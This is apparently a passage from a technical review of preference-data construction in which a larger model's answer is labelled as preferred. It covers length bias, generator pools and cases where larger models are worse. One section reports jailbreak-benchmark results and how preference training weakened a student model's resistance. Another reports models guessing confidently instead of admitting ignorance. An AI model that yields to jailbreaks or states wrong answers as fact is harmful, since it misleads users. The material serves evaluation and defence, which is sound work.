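Olmo 3 kept only pairs with a length difference of at most 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data for its Instruct model. It did not apply this limit to mathematics or code, where longer answers can help. ALMoST's length filter did nearly the opposite, removing only pairs in which the chosen response was the shorter one.

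Controlling length made the model's answers considerably shorter but lowered its scores on some benchmarks, especially in mathematics. The developers preferred the shorter answers in almost all of their informal tests and accepted the lower scores. After reinforcement learning, the version with length control performed better than the one without it. The developers suggest that shorter answers make better use of that stage's 8,000-token limit. Training was also steadier when it started from the length-controlled version than from a higher-scoring one without length control.

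The limit makes the bias smaller but doesn't necessarily change its direction. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer in 80% of the remaining pairs, length still predicts the label 80% of the time. Extreme verbosity should be harder for the student to learn, since no pair shows a large difference. But a small difference can still lead to a large change, as in the experiment where a student trained on pairs with three and two headings learned to write 81. A stricter approach would balance the pairs so that the chosen response is shorter as often as it is longer.

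A length-normalised loss, which divides each response's change in log-probability by its length, is easier to use because it requires no filtering. Curci and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it improves results and reduces length bias, but their own student models did poorly with it. It also doesn't change which responses are labelled as chosen.

Replacing the size rule with a judge can make verbosity worse. For example, when GPT-4o labeled Geng and colleagues' best pairs, the resulting answers were about 200 characters longer than with the size rule's labels.

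### Nine generators without a judge

Curci and colleagues also tested whether a larger pool would help without a judge. Model size is a poor guide across families, since Gemma 2 2B beat Qwen1.5 4B on most of their benchmarks. They therefore sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores for mathematics, instruction following and coding:

- high: Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B
- middle: OLMo 2 1B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Mistral 7B
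- low: Tülu 2 7B, Yi 6B and Qwen2 0.5B

For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, then one model from each, and used the higher-tier model's response as the chosen one. They also tried a smaller pool containing only the models from the earlier single pairs. The table gives the average change over seven benchmarks.

| Student | Average single pair | Smaller pool | Nine generators | Judged data |
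|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 2.54 |

Using nine generators worked better than using the average single pair for three of the four students. The improvement closes just over a quarter of the gap with the judged data. Curci and colleagues see this as support for their theory that variety weakens the shortcuts.

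The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because the improvement comes entirely from the instruction-following test IFEval. The gain on IFEval rose from about 1.5 points with single pairs to 6.6 with nine generators. Over the other six benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points with single pairs and 0.1 with nine generators. IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks used to sort the models into tiers. Choosing generators by how well they follow instructions could produce pairs that are especially good at teaching that skill, whatever the number of generators. This could happen even though, as Curci and colleagues correctly point out, no test questions entered the training data.

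The larger pool also widened the quality gap. Its high and low tiers differ by about 45 points on the sorting benchmarks, compared with about six for Gemma 2 27B and 9B. The smaller pool is a better test of variety because it reuses the same models, and it added only about 0.2 points. One pair, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, did nearly as well as the nine generators, with an average gain of 0.95. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which pair to choose, so a pool may still be safer.

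Tiers also leave part of the shortcut in place. High-tier models always supply the chosen response and low-tier models the rejected one, while the middle tier appears equally often on both sides and cancels out. The average difference in any habit is therefore about two-thirds of the difference between the high and low tiers. If those tiers used bullet points in 90% and 40% of their responses, bullet points would still predict the label about 67% of the time, compared with 75% for a single pair with the same rates. A student that recognised all nine models could get every label right without judging quality.

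A judge sometimes chooses the weaker model's response, so the preferred response no longer always comes from the stronger model. Curci and colleagues note that a developer who has already generated responses from several models can add a judge later. Judging accounts for most of the extra cost of producing judged data.

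## When the larger model gives the worse answer

Wrong labels and stylistic shortcuts can cause problems even when the larger model is better on average. When it is worse on average, the size rule mislabels most pairs whose answers differ in quality.

Often the larger model is stronger in general but worse by the standard the developer cares about. In other cases, parameter count is weak evidence of strength because the two models come from different families or were trained differently.

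### Resistance to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to trick a model into helping with something it would normally refuse. Geng and colleagues tested the models from their main experiment on three jailbreak benchmarks and three benchmarks that measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests. Higher scores mean a safer model.

| Generator | Jailbreak resistance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 66.8 | 71.7 |
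| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.1 | 82.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.6 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.5 | 85.6 |

The 3B Qwen model is better than the 1.5B model at refusing unsafe requests but much easier to jailbreak. The largest difference is on Do-Anything-Now, where the 3B model scored 49.0 and the 1.5B model scored 77.7. If the two models' results were independent, the size rule would be wrong on about 78% of the pairs where only one model resisted the jailbreak. The larger Llama model was safer than the smaller one on all six benchmarks, so this isn't a general effect of size.

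Geng and colleagues also tested the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, after training it on each set of pairs. The first column of scores shows the average over the eleven ordinary benchmarks.

| Preference data | Ordinary benchmarks | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 79.1 |
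| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 74.7 |

The pairs that gave the best general results also reduced jailbreak resistance the most. Refusal scores stayed between 95.6 and 96.5 in every run.

Training on any of the four datasets, including the judged one, lowered jailbreak resistance. Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts, which all came from Tülu 3 and may not have brought out useful differences in safety. The 3B-over-1.5B pairs lowered resistance by 4.4 points more than the judged data did. They conjecture that this happened because the 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the preferred responses came from the less resistant model.

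Results on the individual benchmarks partly support this. The student lost 25.4 points on Do-Anything-Now and 13.0 on JailbreakTrigger, the two benchmarks where the 3B model was weaker than the 1.5B model. But it also lost 7.8 points on WildJailbreakTest, where the 3B model was slightly stronger, compared with 5.3 after training on the judged data.

Another possible explanation is that preference training made the student more willing to do what a prompt asks, including when it shouldn't. In the table, the datasets that improved ordinary benchmark scores more also weakened jailbreak resistance more. Four datasets are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Training on the same Qwen pairs with the labels flipped would help, because the reversed ranking should do less damage.

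### Admitting ignorance

A strong model can also be bad at declining questions it can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026, measures this with a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than declining or answering partially.

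Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2, both overall and in factual accuracy. But Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranks lower overall.

Suppose a developer used Astra's answers as the chosen responses and Argon's as the rejected ones because of the overall ranking, and that both rates held on questions neither model can answer. If the models guessed independently, Astra would guess and Argon wouldn't in 57% of those pairs, while the reverse would happen in about 2%. Of the pairs where only one model guessed, 97% would therefore train the student to guess.

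Whether that makes the ranking wrong overall depends on how much a wrong answer should count against a model. In an invented example using the guess rates above, one model gives 75 right answers and about 15 wrong ones on 100 questions, while another gives 40 right answers and about 2 wrong ones. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 38. The second scores higher once each wrong answer cancels about three right ones. A developer building a quiz assistant and one building a medical assistant could therefore reasonably label the same two responses differently.

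The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the comparison tests labels based on overall strength, not parameter counts. But some very small models have low rates too. LFM3-1.7B came third at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so these low rates may reflect little more than frequent declining. Still, on questions where "I don't know" is the best available answer, the size rule would tend to label that answer as rejected.

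Artificial Analysis (2025) blames the way most benchmarks are graded. They give credit for a correct answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one, so guessing never lowers a model's score and developers have a reason to build models that attempt every question. When a developer ranks generators by such benchmarks, the resulting preference labels encourage the same behavior.

The guessing rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher overall than GPT-6 Astra, but its guessing rate was 59%. The firm had removed some easy questions from the benchmark in between, so the apparent rise may not be real. Either way, a model's general ranking is a poor guide to how often it guesses, and a result for one version may not hold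 for the next.

### Truthfulness and inverse scaling

TruthfulQA at first seemed to be clear evidence against the size rule. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the benchmark in 2021 with questions that invite popular misconceptions, and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. They suggested that larger models were better at imitating human text, including its falsehoods.

The newer chat models that Geng and colleagues tested show the opposite order, with larger models scoring higher on TruthfulQA. Scores rose from 45.4 to 46.5 to 57.2 across the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models, and from 40.0 to 50.6 between the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models. Training on each of the three sets of pairs also raised the student's score, from 46.8 to between 52.1 and 57.7. The questions have been public for years, so newer models may have learned some of the answers. The two smallest Qwen models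 also differ by only 1.1 points, so for that pair, preferring the larger model's answer is little better than chance by this measure.

TruthfulQA was an early example of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another, called hindsight neglect. The model has to say whether someone was right to take a bet, judging by the bet's expected value rather than its outcome. The prompt includes worked examples that are correct but misleading, and in the test question the expected value and the outcome suggest different answers. Models started near chance and fell below it as training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. Larger models were probably better at picking up the misleading pattern.

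Tasks on which larger models do worse were rare, and researchers had designed many of them to expose failures. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, counts 11 from the Inverse Scaling Prize contest and 12 of the 204 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Hakim then looked for the same pattern in ordinary benchmarks, using 31 models and 1,485 problems. Models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than the largest models on 115 of the problems and worse on 715.

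Hakim found that the small models led by an average of 28.4 points on those 115 problems. Luck inflates this gap, because he selected problems on which the small models had won. The problems are scattered across five benchmarks, and a developer couldn't recognise them in advance and reverse the labels. In practice, the wrong labels therefore resemble ordinary label noise. Hakim attributes the reversals mainly to long-winded answers from the large models.

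Models that read images have more recognisable weak spots. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), the larger model did better in 74.8% of comparisons on individual subtasks. The exceptions clustered in visual perception, spatial reasoning across several images, and some science and mathematics subtasks. A developer could group prompts by these areas and check each group separately.

The same study retested 375 cases where the smaller model had been ahead, asking both models to reason step by step. The larger model recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost. It took the lead in 101 cases, while the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96. Some of this recovery would probably have happened on any retest, since the cases had been picked for a result that was partly luck. But the retest suggests that a ranking measured with one prompt may not hold with another, so the check should use the same prompts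 and settings as the dataset.

### Size across model families

Parameter counts are much less informative when the two models come from different developers. Curci and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B beat Qwen1.5 4B on all seven of their benchmarks, averaging 45.4 against 36.0 and leading by 27 points on IFEval. Labeling the larger model's responses as chosen would have favored the weaker model on every skill they measured.

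Their nine-generator pool gives an idea of how often this happens. These are the scores they used to sort the models into tiers:

| Model | GSM8K | IFEval | MBPP (coding) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.7 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7 | 71.4 | 73.9 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.5 | 73.0 | 65.8 | 72.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 67.5 | 64.0 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 46.3 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 47.7 |
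| Mistral 7B | 45.0 | 49.0 | 39.3 | 44.4 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 31.9 | 46.7 | 40.9 | 37.1 |
| Yi 6B | 40.9 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 31.1 | 16.3 | 29.6 | 25.6 |

The nine models make 36 pairs, of which 33 differ in nominal size. In eight of those 33, the larger model has the lower average. Seven of the eight involve OLMo 2 1B or SmolLM2 1.7B, which outscore several models with 6 or 7 billion parameters.

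Ranking by benchmark averages, as Curci and colleagues did, avoids these eight mistakes but can introduce others. OLMo 2 1B is in the middle tier because it is good at mathematics and following instructions. It has the lowest coding score of all nine models, yet the tier rule ranks its responses above those of the three low-tier models on every prompt, including coding prompts. Pairs of OLMo 2 1B with a low-tier model make up about one in nine of the dataset. Ranking the generators separately for each kind of prompt could fix this.

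Even when both models come from the same developer, the larger one isn't always better. The Qwen team's Qwen2 1.5B averaged 40.2 on the seven benchmarks, while its Qwen1.5 4B averaged 36.0. Qwen2 1.5B has fewer than half as many parameters, but its newer generation made up for the difference.

### Same family, different training

Two models from the same family can have learned different things. Sun and colleagues encountered this with ZeroSearch, a method for training models to look up information using a second language model in place of a real search engine. The second model makes the task progressively harder.

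Training Qwen3 8B on preference pairs from the 7B and 3B ZeroSearch models, with the 7B model's responses chosen, lowered its F1 score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. F1 measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. Pairs from the 7B and 3B models of Search-R1, another family of search agents, raised Qwen3 8B's MuSiQue score from 28.9 to 34.7.

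Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models trained against different simulated search engines, which made their tasks differ in difficulty. Each model may therefore have improved in its own way, rather than the larger becoming a better version of the smaller. They saw a similar failure with pairs from SSRL, another method in which models train without outside search.

It is uncertain whether the ranking was reversed. The paper reports a drop in the student's score but doesn't compare the two ZeroSearch models, and a student can get worse even when the chosen model is better, as with the 72B-over-32B pairs. The drop is also small, and in a separate test, repeating the training with different random seeds changed MuSiQue scores by about 3 points. It is safer to conclude that the ZeroSearch pairs failed to help, while the Search-R1 pairs, with the same size difference, clearly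 did.

A successful pair can also teach undesirable behavior. Sun and colleagues had another model examine how the students searched on 500 MuSiQue questions, and checked its annotations themselves. Before training, Qwen3 8B verified the information it found in 57.2% of cases. Training on the Search-R1 pairs reduced this to 5.3%, although the model became much better at adapting its searches. Training on pairs from Qwen3 4B and 1.7B instead raised verification to 75.9%. A developer who cared most about careful checking would have chosen the Qwen3 pairs, despite their lower average score.

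### Checking a ranking on 200 prompts

A small test before building the dataset can catch large reversals. For example, a developer might plan to prefer a 3B model's responses to a 1.5B model's and want to know whether this is safe for jailbreak prompts.

1. Decide what counts as a pass, such as giving no usable help with the harmful request.
2. Draw 200 jailbreak prompts at random from those planned for training.
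3. Have both models answer each prompt, with the settings planned for the dataset.
4. Score all 400 responses without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Count the prompts where only the larger model passed (b) and those where only the smaller one did (c).

Prompts where both models passed or both failed don't affect the gap, which is

gap = (b − c) / n

where n is the number of prompts. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of prompts to another, is

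standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap.

Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, both models resist 88, only the larger resists 22, only the smaller resists 54, and neither resists 36. The larger model resists 55% of the prompts and the smaller one 71%, so the gap is −16 points. The standard error is √(76 − 5.12)/200, or 4.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −24.3 to −7.7. The whole interval is below zero, so the size rule is wrong on average for these prompts.

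Other counts would lead to other decisions:

| Only larger passes | Only smaller passes | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 | +12 | +3.6 to +20.4 | Keep |
| 36 | 30 | +3 | −5.0 to +11.0 | Drop |
| 22 | 54 | −16 | −24.3 to −7.7 | Reverse |

Dropping the label means leaving those prompts out or paying a judge to label them. When the interval includes zero, one model may still be better by a margin too small to detect reliably with 200 prompts. For example, Qwen3 4B led the 1.7B model by about 7 points on the mathematics questions of Sun and colleagues, and the two differed on a fifth of the pairs. A sample of 200 with the same proportions would give an interval from about 1 to 13 points, barely excluding zero. Halving the interval's width would take 800 prompts.

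The smaller model may resist more jailbreaks but still write worse answers in every other respect. The developer should therefore reverse the preference label only on prompts where jailbreak resistance decides which response is better, and can keep the original label on ordinary questions.

Poor scoring makes the test unreliable. A judge that favours long answers will favour a wordy generator, so an answer key or a few careful human readers would be better. Repeating the test for many standards also produces false positives. With ten independent tests and no real gap in any of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one interval will exclude zero.

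Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that training will preserve the trait. Llama 3.2 3B resisted jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet training on that pair lowered the student's resistance by 8.1 points. The developer should therefore run the same 200 prompts on the student before and after training.
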